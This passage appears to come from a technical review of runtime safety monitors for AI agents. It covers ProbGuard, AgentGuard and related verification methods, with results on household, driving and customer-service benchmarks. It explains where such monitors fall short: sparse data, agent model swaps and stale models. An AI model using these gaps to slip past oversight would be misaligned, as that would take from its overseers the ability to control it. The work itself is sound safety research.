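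While the agent runs, PRISM calculates the probability that it will never reach an unsafe state. In one example, a household agent is about to leave the kitchen with the stove on. The probability of staying safe is 0.86, below the threshold of 0.9, so the system adds a warning to the agent's prompt, and the agent can turn off the stove before leaving. In tests with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini in a simulated household, such warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept task completion at 80% of its original level. Stopping the agent instead reduced unsafe behaviour by 94% but lowered task completion more than warnings did.

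Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the method on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. Some traffic rules have deadlines, such as moving off within ten seconds of a green light if the way is clear. The method adds a countdown to the chain's states, and the car breaks the rule if the countdown runs out. Checking the deadline is then an ordinary reachability problem. The researchers learned each chain from 30 runs. The table shows how many seconds before the violation the warning came, for four of the seven scenarios and three thresholds on the probability of staying safe.

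| Scenario | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| First collision | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Second collision | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |

A warning preceded every violation, sometimes by less than a second. The scenarios came from a tool that generates traffic violations, so the training runs contained more violations than ordinary driving logs would.

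Early warnings do not show that the calculated probabilities are accurate. ProbGuard has a PAC guarantee, but the required number of observations grows with the square of a factor that measures how strongly local errors affect the result. In the driving scenarios, this factor is between 10⁷ and 10⁸, so for an error of 0.1 the formula requires more than 10¹⁵ observations of each state. Small errors matter most when, as here, the outcome depends on rare transitions and the property has no step limit. The transitions are rare because a car's state seldom changes from one tenth of a second to the next. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that 30 runs are far too few for the guarantee and also describe a less demanding one for a single property.

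The system can detect only the risks that the expert's conditions describe. One of the paper's examples is a rule that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes with the stove on. If the conditions cover only the stove and the agent's location, absences of one minute and nine minutes are the same state. The system can check the rule only if the state also includes the elapsed time.

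Cho and colleagues tested ProbGuard without such conditions by reimplementing it with one state per activity and treating the activities most typical of failed runs as unsafe. Even with the best of 20 settings for each of five datasets, it scored between 0.53 and 0.72 at predicting failure, while their own classifier scored between 0.70 and 0.94. The classifier had an advantage because it also used message lengths and error rates, but the result suggests that much of ProbGuard's value comes from the expert's knowledge.

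*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning an MDP instead of a Markov chain. The program translates the agent's inputs and outputs into events, uses them to update the MDP while the agent works, and checks quantitative properties with a probabilistic model checker. The review *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) classes AgentGuard as a local safeguard and finds that most monitoring research lacks a complete chain of evidence from safety requirements and simulation to monitoring and audits.

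Some risks can be bounded without learning how an agent moves between states. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) calculates an upper limit on the probability that an agent violates a security policy when the policy depends on unreliable components, such as a detector for personal information. The limit holds however the components' errors are correlated. For example, two detectors that each miss 5% of cases will both miss 0.25% of cases if their errors are independent, but 5% if they fail on the same cases. The limit is valid only if the failure rates used for the components are correct, but these may be easier to measure than the behaviour of a whole agent.

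### When the agent changes

A developer may replace the language model behind an agent several times a year. To test the effect of such a change, Cho and colleagues learned an automaton and a failure classifier from one model's runs and applied them to another's. They could do this with one benchmark, tau2-bench, because it contains runs by four models on the same customer-service tasks.

| Domain | Steps of another model's runs that the automaton can follow | Failure prediction, same model | Failure prediction, another model |
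|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 96.2% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Retail | 97.2% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Telecom | 99.0% | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The possible transitions were nearly the same for all four models, probably because the tools and tasks determine most of them. The transition probabilities differed more. For the worst pair of models, failure prediction scored 0.54, barely better than chance.

Reachability depends on those probabilities. If the new version's choices change the distribution of the next step by up to 0.05, the k-step bound allows the probability of an accident within 20 steps to change by up to 0.64. An MDP of the environment alone avoids this problem, but only for actions that the old agent's logs cover well.

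Continuous updating helps only if the model gives recent data enough weight. Suppose an action never failed in 1,000 uses by the old version of an agent but fails 10% of the time with the new one. After 100 new uses with 10 failures, adding up all the counts gives an estimated failure rate of 10/1,100, or about 0.9%. Suilen and colleagues limited how much old evidence counts in changing environments, and the same limit would help the estimate adjust faster here. ProbGuard does not update its chain during operation, so the chain still describes the unmonitored agent even after ProbGuard's warnings change the agent's behaviour.

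### Logs, sandboxes and the choice of learner

All these studies use passive learning, either by state merging or by counting. The reinforcement-learning studies could have used active learning, since their simulators could reset and execute single steps, which is all that L\*MDP requires. But the agent's training already produced thousands of traces, which IoAlergia could use without additional tests. Tappler and colleagues suggest combining reinforcement learning with active learning in future work.

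Active learning is rarely possible for an agent that works with live services, because the learner can't take back an email or a payment to repeat a test, and the service may limit the number of requests. A sandbox, an isolated copy of the service, removes these obstacles. L\*SMM needed about 45,000 traces for the smaller gridworld, which would take 31 days at one minute per trace. A hundred copies of a sandbox could produce them in under eight hours, although a real service probably has far more states than a gridworld.

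How much work the learning takes also depends on what the developer wants to model. To learn the environment, the learner can call the tools itself, without running a language model, and the resulting MDP applies to every agent that uses those tools. To learn how the agent reacts, the learner has to supply the user's messages and the tools' results, and restore the agent's full context at each reset. Every step also requires a response from the language model.

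A model learned in a sandbox may not describe the live service, where other users change the data and connections fail. The developer can check for differences by running the live service's ordinary logs through the model. An output that has probability zero in the model reveals a difference immediately, and the Hoeffding test can show where the frequencies disagree. This check does not cover actions that no agent has yet tried on the live service.
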